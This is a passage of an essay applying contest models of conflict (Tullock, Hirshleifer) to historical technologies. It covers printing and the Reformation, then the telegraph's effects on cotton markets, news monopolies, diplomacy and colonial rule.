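Tullock's formula implies that there can never be peace, because if neither side makes any effort, either one can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent with the slightest effort. Hirshleifer therefore proposed a rival formula in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts rather than their ratio. A side that does nothing then keeps some chance of success, just as a country that surrenders may keep some of its wealth because the victor can't find all of it. Hirshleifer thought that the ratio formula suited conditions like an open battlefield with full information, and that the difference formula suited places with refuges, poor information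 and tired victors.

The test's result depends on the choice of formula. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is 100 and the first unit of effort adds 1 to a side's expected winnings. If effort costs 1 per unit, neither side gains by starting a fight, so they share the prize peacefully. If the cost falls to 0.5 for both, the first unit brings in twice what it costs, and they fight. Under Tullock's formula, the same equal fall in costs changed neither side's chances.

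The rival formula can also lead one side to submit. When Hirshleifer made the prize worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the side that valued it more spent about 66, while the other spent nothing and kept a 7 percent share. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* adds insurgency and war to peace and submission as possible outcomes, and identifies advances in weaponry as an important cause of conflict and, less often, of its end. The effects can also change direction. Trager and colleagues (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model states that may fight or keep the peace, and find that the states' welfare first falls and then rises as attack gains the advantage over defence.

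### When an outsider joins

The discussion so far assumes that the parties stay the same, but a technology may also let new ones join. Joining a dispute usually has a one-time fixed cost, such as buying a press or training a militia. An outsider joins if that cost is lower than what it expects to gain from the contest.

Each contestant's expected gain shrinks as more join. With Tullock's formula, a prize of 100, a decisiveness of 1 and equal running costs, two contestants can expect 25 each, three about 11 and four about 6. If the fixed cost is 15, a third party stays out. If it falls to 10, the third party enters, and the expected gain of each original contestant drops from 25 to about 11, even though their own costs have not changed. Total spending rises from 50 to about 67.

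High decisiveness can keep newcomers away. The formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a third contestant an expected payoff, before the fixed cost, of about 22 at a decisiveness of 0.5 but nothing at 1.5, so at 1.5 no fall in the fixed cost would attract one. High running costs can also keep newcomers out. It follows from Corchón's results that if two sides with unit costs of 1 are already competing at a decisiveness of 1, an outsider's first unit of effort is worth 2, so anyone whose unit cost is above 2 will stay out even if joining is free.

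Outsiders also compare the contest with their other options. *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* discusses the idea that people keep joining until the expected payoff is no better than the return on other investments. Somebody who can earn 12 in an ordinary trade won't give it up for a contest worth 11, but might if the trade came to pay only 8. A technology can therefore draw people into a conflict without lowering the cost of taking part, by reducing what they can earn elsewhere.

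Lower costs can also make a new method worthwhile for existing rivals. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) applies Tullock's formula to cyberattacks in which both sides can use AI. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger whatever the defender does. It also weakens the defender's AI, which helps only if the defender has some. While AI was expensive to adopt, attackers could reasonably stay with conventional methods until defenders had installed enough AI to make weakening it worthwhile. On this account, the defenders' own spending led attackers to adopt AI. Bono offers this as an interpretation of how the arms race began and does not test it against records of attacks. Bono argues that the fixed cost of adoption is now close to zero, so attackers use AI whatever defenders do.

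### Questions for each case

The examples suggest what to ask about printing, the telegraph and the other historical cases:

- Whose costs or gains did the technology change, and did it change them by the same proportion for everyone?
- Did anybody's best strategy change, or did people do more of what they were already doing?
- Did an advantage in effort come to count for more or for less?
- Could somebody take part who couldn't before, and would a settlement now need that party's consent?
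- Did some people come to depend on others who controlled a part of the technology, such as a cable or a patent, that they couldn't do without?

The contest model doesn't cover the last question, because its contestants need nothing from each other. For the others, it gives the direction of a change but not its size. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these formulas when they wrote in 2007, so a precise figure for the decisiveness of the Reformation is unlikely to exist.

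The model also takes people's aims as given. In Corchón's equations, the chance of winning depends on each side's cost of effort divided by the value it puts on the prize. A side that values the prize three times as much as its rival does has the same 75 percent chance as one whose effort costs a third as much as its rival's. If pamphlets made Luther's followers more devout as well as better informed, the result alone couldn't show which change had helped them. Separating the two would require evidence about prices, preferably from before the outcome was known.

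Another assumption is that everybody knows the payoffs. American factory owners had electricity from the 1890s but took decades to learn how best to use it, so a strategy may become the best one long before anybody adopts it. People can also adopt a new strategy because they wrongly believe it pays. Whether behaviour changes soon after a technology arrives is therefore rather weak evidence of whether incentives have changed.

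Finally, no court or government constrains the contestants in these models. Garfinkel and Skaperdas expect laws and norms to develop that limit the use of force. They also note that rivals can have a short-run reason to bargain because fighting is destructive, though a side that cares enough about the future may still fight, because fighting can change the rivals' positions for years in ways that a series of short-run bargains doesn't. Institutions also decide who gets to use a technology, which can change rivals' relative costs far more than improving the technology could, as when a prince licenses one printer and jails another.

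## Printing: cheap copies and the Reformation

Princes mostly left printers alone in the first decades after Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Mainz, around 1450. No guild controlled the trade, so anyone who could raise the money could print. Economists can therefore study how prices, competition and the choice of texts changed before rulers began to interfere.

In a summary for the London School of Economics, the economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold report that the raw price of books fell by 2.4 percent a year for over a century. At that rate, a book that cost 100 at the start would cost about 9 a hundred years later. After adjusting for changes in content and appearance, they find a fall of 1.7 percent a year, which would bring 100 down to about 18. Estimates of how many volumes had been printed by 1500 range from nearly 8 million in Rubin (2012), *Printing and Protestants*,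 to about 20 million in *What is an Incunabulum?*, which gives almost 200 million for the following century.

### Why printers wanted controversy

Printing saved money by spreading one large cost over many copies. Dittmar and Seabold (2017), in *New Media and Market Structure*, give the example of the Ripoli press in Italy, which in 1483 spent 3 florins per 20 pages to set the type for Plato's dialogues and then printed almost 1,000 copies. A good scribe charged 1 florin to write out 20 pages once. Leaving aside paper and presswork, printing cost the same as hand copying for three copies and far less for a thousand. Starting a press was expensive, however, since a full set of equipment in the mid-1500s cost 4 to 10 years of a skilled worker's wages.

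A scribe could live on commissions from a few patrons, but a printer had to find hundreds of buyers for the same text. At first the Church was one of the best customers. According to Rubin, it used presses to print ordinances, popular works of piety, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, which Luther later attacked. Almost all early printed books were in Latin. An observer in 1500 could reasonably have concluded that the press was amplifying the Church's influence.

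Competition gave printers a reason to look for other texts, because it reduced what they could earn from selling the same books as their neighbours. Books were heavy and spoiled when wet, so printers usually reprinted texts locally and competed mainly with firms in the same city. About 40 percent of cities with a press had only one firm and about 20 percent had two, and firms often agreed not to compete. But when another firm entered a city, book prices there fell by 25 percent, about as much as they generally fell over twelve years.

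Luther's quarrel with Rome gave printers plenty to publish. Printers in Basel had concentrated on Latin scholarship for the university until Adam Petri came to dominate the local market in Lutheran works. Printers' choices often had little to do with their beliefs. All five major firms in Strasbourg printed Protestant texts, including one run by a committed Catholic, and Johan Knappe of Erfurt published both Luther and the papal bull condemning him.

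City councils also affected the choice, because they gave printers official work and most councils opposed the reformers at first. A city's only printer could lose that work by publishing Luther, and the council might encourage a competitor. Where there were several firms, one usually held the council's contract and the others had much less to lose. Dittmar and Seabold found no early advocates of the Reformation among the known city printers, as one would expect if contracts influenced printers more than their religious beliefs did.

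Texts in German attracted far more buyers than texts in Latin could. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023), in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, find that religious printing in the vernacular rose sharply right after 1517. It rose most in Protestant cities, but it also rose in Catholic ones, and non-religious texts followed a similar pattern. Presumably the Church's defenders had to answer in German or leave lay readers to their opponents. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, reports that historians estimate printers produced some ten million pamphlet copies between 1518 and 1530.

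Most people couldn't read these pamphlets, but clergy and educated laypeople spread the ideas by preaching and reading aloud. In Zürich, a printer and his workers broke the Lenten fast in front of the pastor Ulrich Zwingli. The authorities arrested the printers, and Zwingli defended them in a sermon that then circulated as a pamphlet. The Church had long controlled religious argument by deciding who could preach and teach. It could still silence a preacher, but this was much less effective at suppressing his arguments once people could buy the sermon.

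### Printers' deaths as a natural experiment

Printers may have gathered in cities where people already leaned towards reform, in which case competition among printers would correlate with Protestant books without causing them. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, avoid this problem by using printers' deaths as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the cause under study.

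A master printer's skills and contacts were hard to replace, so a printer's death usually weakened the firm. It also broke up agreements between firms. In 1480 the two largest printers in Venice, Nicholas Jenson and Johannes de Colonia, formed a syndicate that collapsed within a year because both men died. New competitors tended to enter after such deaths. Deaths before 1517 presumably had nothing to do with how a city would later respond to Luther, so if cities that lost a printer before then went on to publish more Protestant works, extra competition is a likely reason.

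The 2017 draft of the study covers 191 German-speaking cities and uses printers' deaths between 1508 and 1517. Cities with more printers have more deaths, so Dittmar and Seabold adjust for the number of firms in the previous decade. To determine which side of the Reformation thousands of publications supported, they trained a statistical model on the wording of titles by 459 writers whose religion is known. The model classified 86 percent of those writers correctly.

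| Effect of one more printer before the Reformation | Simple comparison of cities | Using printers' deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Protestant publications, 1518–1554 | 35 more | 134 more |
| Catholic publications, 1518–1554 | 17 more (could be chance) | 56 more |

Competition seems to have produced more religious argument on both sides, with a larger increase in the number of Protestant works. The simple comparison suggests that it mainly helped the Protestants, but the estimates from printers' deaths show Catholic output rising as well. Those estimates are imprecise, and the true Protestant figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15 and 250. Even an equal increase would have been bad for the Church, though, because the Church had more to lose from an open argument than its critics did.

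Business books followed a similar pattern. When a printer of merchants' manuals died, new firms entered that part of the trade and the number of manuals rose. The deaths of other printers had little effect on manuals. This makes the explanation more convincing, because religious enthusiasm is not a plausible reason for the spread of accounting textbooks.

From the 1520s, many German cities passed Reformation laws, which changed church services, set up public schools and expanded social welfare. Cities that had printed more Protestant works between 1518 and 1521 were more likely to pass such a law by 1554. An increase of one standard deviation in Protestant output was associated with a rise of 6 to 9 percentage points in the chance of a law. The estimates based on printers' deaths also show a positive effect, but it is no longer statistically significant when Dittmar and Seabold compare only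 cities in the same region. Too few neighbouring cities differed in their printers' deaths to settle the question. The evidence that the pamphlets led to new laws is therefore weaker than the evidence that competition led to more pamphlets, which is fairly good.

### Did a press make a city Protestant?

Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, finds that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Since rich and literate cities might have welcomed both the press and the reformers, Rubin uses distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities tended to get presses sooner, but living near Mainz should not otherwise have affected anyone's religion. The 2012 version of the paper estimates the effect at 52 percentage points in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. Rubin suggests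 that politics and the further spread of printing came to matter more as the century went on.

Zhao argues that distance from Mainz or from Luther's town of Wittenberg is a poor instrument. The economist Davide Cantoni had earlier found that German cities closer to Wittenberg were more likely to become Protestant. Zhao repeated the calculation with 25 other places, including an arbitrary point in the Black Forest, and distance from 24 of them also predicted Protestantism. Being near Rome or Vienna, the seat of the Catholic Habsburgs, seemed to make a city more Protestant.

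Zhao then simulated a country in which the outcome depended only on distance from one randomly chosen place, and tested distance from a second place that had no influence on it. The second distance was statistically significant about 94 percent of the time, whereas a sound test would give a false alarm about 5 percent of the time. This happens because neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. If one corner of a country is mostly Protestant, distance from almost any point will help to distinguish that corner from the rest. Zhao adds that more than 120 cities had presses by 1480, so it is hard to see why distance from Mainz should still have been an obstacle to printing in 1500.

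The link between presses and Protestantism may well be real, but the 29-point figure no longer looks like a reliable measure of the press's effect. The evidence from printers' deaths holds up better because it doesn't use distance as an instrument. However, Dittmar and Seabold adjust for distance from Wittenberg in some of their calculations, which Zhao also warns against.

Zhao's criticism also helps explain how the press mattered. Most of Luther's pamphlets that were printed in several cities appeared both within and beyond 400 kilometres of Wittenberg, and 83 percent of those did so within the same year. Lack of access to Luther's ideas therefore doesn't explain well why a city stayed Catholic. But a text that crossed the Empire in weeks still needed a local printer willing to reprint it, and competition could affect the printer's decision.

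### Who gained from the monasteries

The Reformation also changed the bargain between rulers and the Church. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) describes this bargain as a market. A prince needed religious authorities to endorse his rule, and in return he gave them land, tax exemptions and a share of political power. While there was only one church, it could demand a lot. Once Protestant theologians offered an alternative, princes could secure an endorsement while giving up less.

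Cantoni and colleagues find that rulers in 16 of 18 Protestant territories enriched themselves significantly from church property, and that the number of monasteries near towns in Protestant territories fell by more than two-thirds by 1600. Count Enno II of East Frisia turned a monastery into a summer residence. By 1565 the Landgrave of Hesse was receiving 25,000 guilders a year from monastery lands, about a seventh of the state's revenue.

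Few reformers had wanted this. Their theologians had proposed spending the money on pastors, schools and the poor, but the rulers of Pomerania and Württemberg rejected an agreement that assigned the land to church uses. Cantoni and colleagues quote the historian R. H. Tawney, who wrote that the political consequences came "without design, and against the intention of most reformers".

The movement of money changed what students studied and what was built. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly took secular jobs, especially in administration, and fewer students chose theology. New construction shifted from churches to palaces and administrative buildings. Before 1517, graduates were already moving away from church careers, at a similar pace in the universities that would become Protestant and those that would stay Catholic. The two groups diverged only afterwards, which is fairly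 strong evidence that the Reformation caused the difference.

Rulers who stayed Catholic gained too. Within Catholic areas, building near a Protestant border changed more like building in Protestant areas than building further away did. This suggests that some of the change came from having a rival church nearby rather than from Protestant belief. But these findings measure the effects of the Reformation, whatever caused it. To the extent that causes other than printing made the Reformation possible, they also help explain the palaces.

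### The press in other places

Cologne was one of the early centres of German printing but rejected the Reformation, so cheap copies alone were not enough to turn a city against Rome. *Printing money*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, names Cologne as a city where a few publishers dominated and censorship was stricter. That fits the argument about competition, but one city isn't enough evidence to tell whether the lack of competitors made censorship easier or strict censorship kept competitors out.

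Italian cities had presses from the late 1460s and 1470s and stayed Catholic, but printing still seems to have raised professors' pay there. According to the LSE summary, the median professor at an Italian university earned the same as a skilled worker before printing arrived, and salaries rose sharply as presses spread. Professors of scientific subjects such as astronomy and medicine gained most. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove that printing caused the increase.

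The Ottoman Empire is a harder case. The Ottomans adopted new weapons quickly but took almost three centuries to approve printing in Turkish in the Arabic script. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin, 2012) attributes the delay to the same need for religious endorsement. The sultans relied on Muslim religious authorities for their legitimacy, and they restricted mass printing because it would have weakened those authorities. They relaxed the restriction in the eighteenth century, once they had other sources of legitimacy. On this account, the sultans kept the press out because they expected it to restructure their relationship with the religious authorities.

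The historian Kathryn Schwartz doubts that the Ottoman sultans banned printing at all. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023), Schwartz argues that the surviving sources don't support a ban. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz 2017) traces the story of a ban by two sultans to early modern Europe. Ottoman writers adopted the story in the nineteenth century, and historians made it the accepted account in the twentieth. Schwartz also objects to asking why the Ottomans did not print, because people who ask this still expect print to revolutionise a society.

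Jewish printers in Istanbul were producing Hebrew books by 1493. In 1727 the sultan issued a decree in favour of printing, which lists as many as ten benefits, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. Yet printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the following century. The delay after 1727 weakens the explanation that prohibition held printing back, because little was printed even with official approval. Perhaps readers were satisfied with what scribes offered, or too few people could read to make printing profitable. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin could still be right that rulers discouraged printing without a formal ban, but the best evidence for this would be printers who wanted to use Arabic type and couldn't get permission.

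China had cheap copies long before Europe. The oldest surviving printed book with a date is a Buddhist text from 868, which Chinese printers made by carving whole pages into wooden blocks. Printers needed no stock of metal type and could store the blocks to make more copies when buyers appeared, so small editions could be profitable. The government printed the Confucian classics in the tenth century, and commercial printers later sold large numbers of books to candidates for the civil service examinations.

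China's civil service examinations rewarded knowledge of state-approved texts. Cheaper books probably helped more families compete for office, but the state still set the questions and chose the winners. Printing's effect there looks much closer to amplification than its effect in Germany does. The comparison is imperfect because the two places differed in printing method as well as institutions. Still, China had no single church whose income and authority depended on being the only route to salvation, so a critic with a press had no similar monopoly to break.

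### Eisenstein and Johns

Historians also disagree about what the press contributed. Elizabeth Eisenstein, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), argued that it transformed European learning by making texts stable. Scribes introduced new errors each time they copied a book. A printer could give scholars in distant cities the same table or map and correct mistakes in the next edition, so knowledge could accumulate.

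Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were far less dependable. Printers pirated and altered texts, and readers often had good reason to doubt what they were buying. Books became trustworthy because booksellers, authors and learned societies worked for generations to make them so. Johns therefore saw fixity as something people achieved with the press, not as a property of the machine. The two historians debated the matter in the *American Historical Review* in 2002.

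Reformation printing provides some evidence for Johns. Zhao notes that false imprints were widespread, with many works printed elsewhere naming Wittenberg as their place of printing. It may therefore be safer to treat thousands of cheap copies, rather than the thousands of identical copies that Qadri and colleagues describe, as a structural consequence of the press.

The accuracy of printed copies matters less for the Reformation than for astronomy. A wrong number in a pirated table is a serious problem for an astronomer who copies it, but a pirated sermon with misprints can still turn a reader against indulgences. Rubin responds similarly to Johns's argument that the culture of handwritten books lasted well over a century after Gutenberg. He the survival of that culture doesn't weaken the case for the press's importance, because scribes couldn't copy a pamphlet fast enough to keep up with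 a debate. Johns has the better case on accuracy, but Eisenstein's broader claim that print changed how ideas spread still holds.

### Old and new in the Reformation

| Relationship | What was old | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reformers and Rome | Complaints about indulgences and the clergy | Appealing to lay readers in many cities became a much better strategy |
| Rulers and the Church | Disputes over land, taxes and appointments | A ruler could get religious approval from a rival church |
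| Printers and city councils | Councils wanted to control dissent | A new group of businesses could profit from it |
| Lutherans and Zwinglians | Neither group existed | A new conflict began |

Strong amplification does not fit this case, because the monasteries lost their dominant position and several actors' best strategies changed. Weak amplification still fits, because rulers had wanted church land for centuries, and even Emperor Charles V, a leading defender of the Catholic Church, took over the domain of the Bishop of Utrecht. The effects of the press also depended heavily on local institutions.

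Nobles and ordinary believers in Bohemia became parties to a religious conflict without printing, which is a reason not to credit the press with too much. After the Church burned Jan Hus, his followers fought off several crusades and won a settlement in 1436 that let them keep some of their religious practices, before Gutenberg introduced his press. But their movement remained mostly Bohemian, whereas Luther's spread through much of Germany within a few years.

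The dispute over indulgences became a new conflict in the sense that the original parties could no longer settle it by themselves. If Luther and the pope had somehow agreed about salvation in 1540, the Landgrave of Hesse would still have had to decide whether to give up his income from the monasteries. Protestant princes had formed a military alliance in 1530 partly to protect such gains. The Peace of Augsburg, which ended this stage of the conflict in 1555, let most rulers choose the religion of their own territories. Neither the princes nor their interest in church land was new, but a settlement about doctrine now needed their consent.

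The quarrel between Lutherans and Zwinglians is an even clearer case, because neither side existed in 1516. Luther, Zwingli and other leading reformers met at Marburg in 1529 and agreed on almost everything, but their disagreement over whether Christ was physically present in the bread and wine kept the two sides apart.

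## The telegraph: fast messages, markets and empires

Printing made texts cheap to copy, but until the 1840s news still moved at the speed of transport, except along a few chains of signal towers. When President William Harrison died in Washington in 1841, newspapers reported his death five days later in Cleveland and nine days later in St. Louis. In 1844 Samuel Morse opened an electric telegraph line between Washington and Baltimore. The communication scholar James Carey thought the most important fact about the telegraph was that it separated communication from transport. News could now reach a destination before a train or a cargo did, which gave people there time to act.

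Better transport had already made news travel much faster on land before the telegraph. News from Washington took about six days to reach Boston in 1817 and less than three in 1841. The change was far more abrupt across the Atlantic, where steamships usually took about ten days. A cable that opened on 28 July 1866 cut this to about one day, including the time clerks spent relaying messages at intermediate stations.

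Sending a message by the transatlantic cable was very expensive. A light letter from the United States to Britain cost 24 cents, while Scientific American paid £24, or $120 in gold, to send twenty words by cable, according to its August 1866 article *Cost to Message London Is “Exorbitant”*. PBS reports that in 1867 customers used only 5 percent of the cable's capacity. The company halved its rate to $46.80 for ten words, and daily revenue rose from $2,500 to $2,800, so paid traffic must have more than doubled. Rates fell further after a French group laid a rival cable in 1869. In the early years, though, only people with a great deal at stake had reason to send messages this way, mostly merchants, newspapers and governments.

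### Cotton prices in New York and Liverpool

American cotton merchants bought in New York, shipped to Liverpool and sold to British mills. They had to guess what the mills would pay when the cotton arrived, and before the transatlantic telegraph cable opened, their latest news from Liverpool was about ten days old. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, measured how the cable changed this trade. The data come from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury* and cover 604 working days, half before the cable opened and half after. Both newspapers printed the dates of their foreign prices, which shows what merchants knew on any given day.

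| Daily average | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest Liverpool news in New York (working days) | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Liverpool price (pence per pound) | 18.11 | 13.16 |
| New York price (pence per pound) | 15.55 | 11.51 |
| Gap between the two prices | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Exports from New York to Liverpool (bales) | 460 | 632 |

The price gap fell by 35 percent and exports rose by 37 percent. The variance of the gap, which measures how widely it swung from day to day, fell by 93 percent.

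Comparing the years before and after the cable could easily mislead, because the American Civil War had ended only three months before the first of them began. The cable's timing reduces this problem, because nobody could have planned around it. One earlier cable had worked for three weeks in 1858, others had snapped, and the ship's speed in laying the last one depended on the weather. Steinwender also used delays caused by storms, which held up some steamships before July 1866, and by cable breaks, which sometimes stopped messages for a few days after that. Each extra day's delay in the news was associated with price swings about 23 percent larger. When Steinwender separated these daily delays from the overall change in July 1866, the figure dropped to 15 percent and was no longer statistically significant at the usual level.

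The best evidence is which news moved New York prices. Before the cable, they responded to the ten-day-old Liverpool price that a steamship had just delivered, not to the previous day's price, which had not yet reached New York. After July 1866, they responded to the telegraphed price and no longer to the ten-day-old one. Recovery from the war is unlikely to explain that switch.

The average gap fell less as a share of the New York price, from about 16 to only 14 percent, because cotton also became more than a quarter cheaper in both ports. Steinwender measures the gap in pence because most transport costs depended on weight, and reports that the results also hold for proportional prices. But cheaper cotton can't explain the much larger fall in the swings. Steinwender puts the total gain at 8 percent of the value of American cotton exports, about three-quarters of it from smaller swings,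 because cotton now reached the mills when they needed it.

### Betting on later prices

Carey argued that the telegraph took away one of merchants' main ways of making money, arbitrage between cities. A trader who knew that wheat was cheap in Cincinnati and expensive in St. Louis could buy in one and sell in the other. Once everybody knew both prices, the difference shrank towards the cost of transport. Speculators then turned from price differences between places to price differences between dates. They traded futures, which are contracts to deliver a standard grade of a good at a fixed price on a later date. Carey saw a connection between the opening of Chicago's exchange in 1848 and the telegraph's arrival in the city that year.

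Economic history supports the direction of this argument better than its timing. Price differences between American cities roughly halved between 1816–1830 and 1830–1842, before the telegraph. In the 1820s a disturbance in eastern markets took two years to affect prices in Cincinnati, but by 1840 it took four months. Canals and turnpikes must have caused much of this change. Contracts for goods that had not yet arrived also predate the telegraph, since the East India Company was trading warrants for goods in 1733. Carey mentioned most of this and conceded that the case was overdrawn.

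Cotton fits the argument more closely. Steinwender notes that historians usually date transatlantic cotton futures to 1868 or 1869, with organised trading following in the 1870s. Merchants who could sell cotton while it was still at sea no longer had to gamble on the price at arrival, which changed the best way to run the business for many of them. People who never meant to own cotton could now trade futures too. Contracts for unseen cotton required an agreed standard of quality as well as the cable, and both exchanges already used the same seven grades.

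The price gap fell by 35 percent but exports rose by 37 percent, so the total difference between what merchants paid and what Liverpool buyers paid them fell by only about 11 percent on average, before transport costs. Part of that loss was probably a reward for risk, which merchants now took less of. Steinwender also found that the trade was no more concentrated after the cable than before, with market shares about as spread out as if twenty equal firms had divided it. Strong amplification would require the same firms to have stayed on top, which this finding doesn't show.

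### Western Union and the Associated Press

Merchants could read the latest foreign prices for free, because the exchanges provided Reuters' telegrams in their newsrooms. But the merchants had no control over the wires. Congress paid for Morse's first line and then declined to extend it, so private companies built the American network.

A single line was fairly cheap, and small companies multiplied, but they could not match the number of connections a large network offered. A company that connects ten towns can carry messages between 45 pairs of them. Two such companies with separate towns serve 90 pairs, but if they merge they can serve 190, with hardly any new wire. Blondheim's *Rehearsal for media regulation* describes how Western Union began buying up small Midwestern companies in the mid-1850s and absorbed its main eastern rival after the Civil War. By 1866 it had more than 90 percent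 of the business.

News became a bottleneck for a related reason. Blevins's summary of Blondheim's book *News over the Wires* explains that an early wire carried only one message at a time. Whoever controlled a line therefore decided whose news arrived first. Inland newspapers depended on New York, where ships brought the news from Europe. The telegraph might have freed them from that dependence, but a group of New York newspapers, which had founded the Associated Press in 1846, used the wires to sell the news they received first to the rest of the country. Blondheim calls the Associated Press the first private national monopoly in the United States and Western Union the first industrial one.

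Western Union and the Associated Press protected each other. According to Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph*, Western Union charged the Associated Press much less than a rival news service would have had to pay, and the Associated Press shielded Western Union from criticism in the newspapers. The arrangement also made it hard for a rival telegraph company to win the largest buyer of news telegrams. Blevins reports that in the 1880s the Associated Press secretly agreed to supply some regional news brokers and exclude others in return for a kickback. It also presented its reports as objective while favouring the Republican Rutherford Hayes in the disputed presidential election of 1876.

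New York's newspapers were already ahead before the telegraph, so amplification explains a good part of their success. It explains less well why editors elsewhere came to depend on one supplier for the news that readers expected every morning. That dependence outlasted the people who first profited from it. *The telegraphed dailies*, a Times Higher Education review of Blondheim's book, describes how a rival group based in Chicago came to dominate the news market with Western Union and took over the name Associated Press in 1897.

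In Britain, by contrast, the government bought out the domestic telegraph companies and ran the network through the Post Office from 1870. Both countries still ended up with one dominant network. In Qadri and colleagues' terms, this suggests that concentration was close to a structural consequence of the telegraph, whereas private ownership was contingent.

### One expensive telegram to Paris

Governments could afford the Atlantic cable, though sometimes with difficulty. *A Cable from Napoleon* recounts that French troops occupied Mexico City in 1863 and that Napoleon III put an Austrian archduke, Maximilian, on a Mexican throne the next year. After the Civil War, the United States pressed France to leave. Napoleon agreed to withdraw in stages but then postponed the first departure, due in November 1866.

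The American secretary of state, William Seward, sent a protest by cable on 23 November. Its 780 words became 1,237 groups of numbers in code, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1866* (2024). Transmission took more than six hours and introduced more than 35 errors. *Under the Wire* (Steury, 2004), a review of a book by the historian David Nickles, reports that the cable cost $19,540.50, while Seward's department had been spending just under $80 a month on cables.

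The telegram began to arrive in Paris early on 26 November, and the last part came through the following afternoon. Weber's *Seward's Other Folly* quotes the American envoy, John Bigelow, who thought Seward had written it "more for the edification of Congress than for mine", since the emperor already wanted his troops home more than any American did. The last French troops left in March 1867. The cable had let Seward intervene from Washington within days, with an eye on Congress, in a matter that his envoy in Paris understood better. But the telegram probably did not change what France did.

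### Did faster messages make crises worse?

Some contemporaries hoped the telegraph would prevent wars. Nickles, in *Under the Wire*, finds that it strengthened foreign ministries at the expense of their envoys and shortened disputes, which left statesmen more likely to decide emotionally and under pressure from a belligerent public. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* quotes two officials who made similar complaints. Edmund Hammond, who ran the British Foreign Office staff from 1854 to 1873, thought the telegraph tempted people to answer offhand what they ought to think over. Sir Horace Rumbold, the ambassador in Vienna, deplored the "telegraphic demoralisation of those who formerly had to act for themselves".

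The *Trent* affair, one of Nickles's three main cases, shows how slow communication could help prevent a war. In November 1861 an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from the *Trent*, a British mail steamer. There was no working Atlantic cable, so the news took nearly three weeks to reach London, and the British demand for the envoys' release took more than two weeks to reach Washington. Tempers had cooled by the time the American government gave way in late December. Yet slow news could also help to start a war. In June 1812 Congress declared war on Britain two days after the British government announced it would lift trade restrictions that were one of the main American grievances.

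The July 1914 crisis began slowly and then sped up. Austria-Hungary took more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to send Serbia an ultimatum, and Steury argues from this delay that speed can't have been the problem. But Austria-Hungary declared war five days after the ultimatum, and a week later most of the great powers were fighting. On 29 July a telegram from the German emperor persuaded the Russian emperor to call off a general mobilisation, but by the next afternoon his ministers had talked him into ordering it again. Telegrams carried appeals for restraint as quickly as threats, but they left leaders very little time to act on those appeals.

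Old habits and high prices also limited the effect. On 13 July 1914 Frank Mallett, an American vice-consul in Budapest, mailed Washington a warning of war instead of telegraphing it, because his superiors had told him to save money. The letter arrived on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war. Steury suspects that envoys exaggerated their losses and that senior ones kept most of their influence. Publishers Weekly's *Under the Wire* (2003), another review of the book, reports that Nickles concludes the telegraph did not always deprive diplomats of their autonomy. The loss of discretion seems real but uneven, and a handful of crises is too few to show whether the telegraph made war more likely overall.

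The telegraph's effect on spying is clearer. To read a letter, a spy had to intercept it on its way, but telegrams passed through the offices of companies and foreign governments that could copy them without the sender's knowledge. The Royal Navy cut Germany's undersea cables during the First World War, so in January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, had to send a secret proposal to Mexico through the American State Department's channel, which ran over British-controlled cables. He proposed that Mexico enter the war against the United States and recover its lost territories. British codebreakers read the message and passed it to Washington without revealing how they had obtained it. The news broke on 1 March, and the United States declared war on Germany about a month later. German submarine attacks had already made war likely, but the affair shows the danger of depending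 on an enemy's cables.

### London and its colonies

Colonial officials had more discretion to lose to the telegraph than envoys did. The historian Daniel Headrick notes that in the 1830s an exchange of letters between Britain and India could take two years. By the 1870s an official could telegraph London and get an answer the same day.

When Indian soldiers rebelled against British rule in May 1857, India had a telegraph network but no cable to Britain. Operators in Delhi wired a warning to the Punjab, where British commanders disarmed several Indian regiments before they could join the revolt. According to TheArticle, the news took 40 days to reach Trieste, on the Adriatic. The telegraph therefore strengthened the colonial government against its subjects but barely sped up communication with London.

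Faster orders from London made disobedience by colonial officials more obvious, but ministers still had to be willing to punish it, and a governor could present them with a war they did not want to lose. Two British officials defied the same government in 1878. Sir Bartle Frere, in southern Africa, issued the ultimatum that led to the Zulu War, against London's wishes and before any cable had reached the region. Lord Lytton, the viceroy of India, had a cable, but he sent a mission towards Kabul although London had telegraphed him to wait, and a war with Afghanistan followed. Carey's argument that undersea cables later let the capital dictate to the colonies, instead of merely responding to them, therefore seems too simple.

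Carey also claimed that heavy overseas investment required the control that cables made possible. But London investors had lent large sums to Latin American governments and American railways well before 1866. Still, Wache (2023) estimates that the telegraph more than doubled the flow of British capital to the countries it reached. The estimate relies on the ruggedness of the seabed, which made some cables harder to lay but shouldn't otherwise have affected lending. Businesses gained more than governments, which suggests that investors mainly valued better news about distant firms and that political control mattered less than Carey thought.

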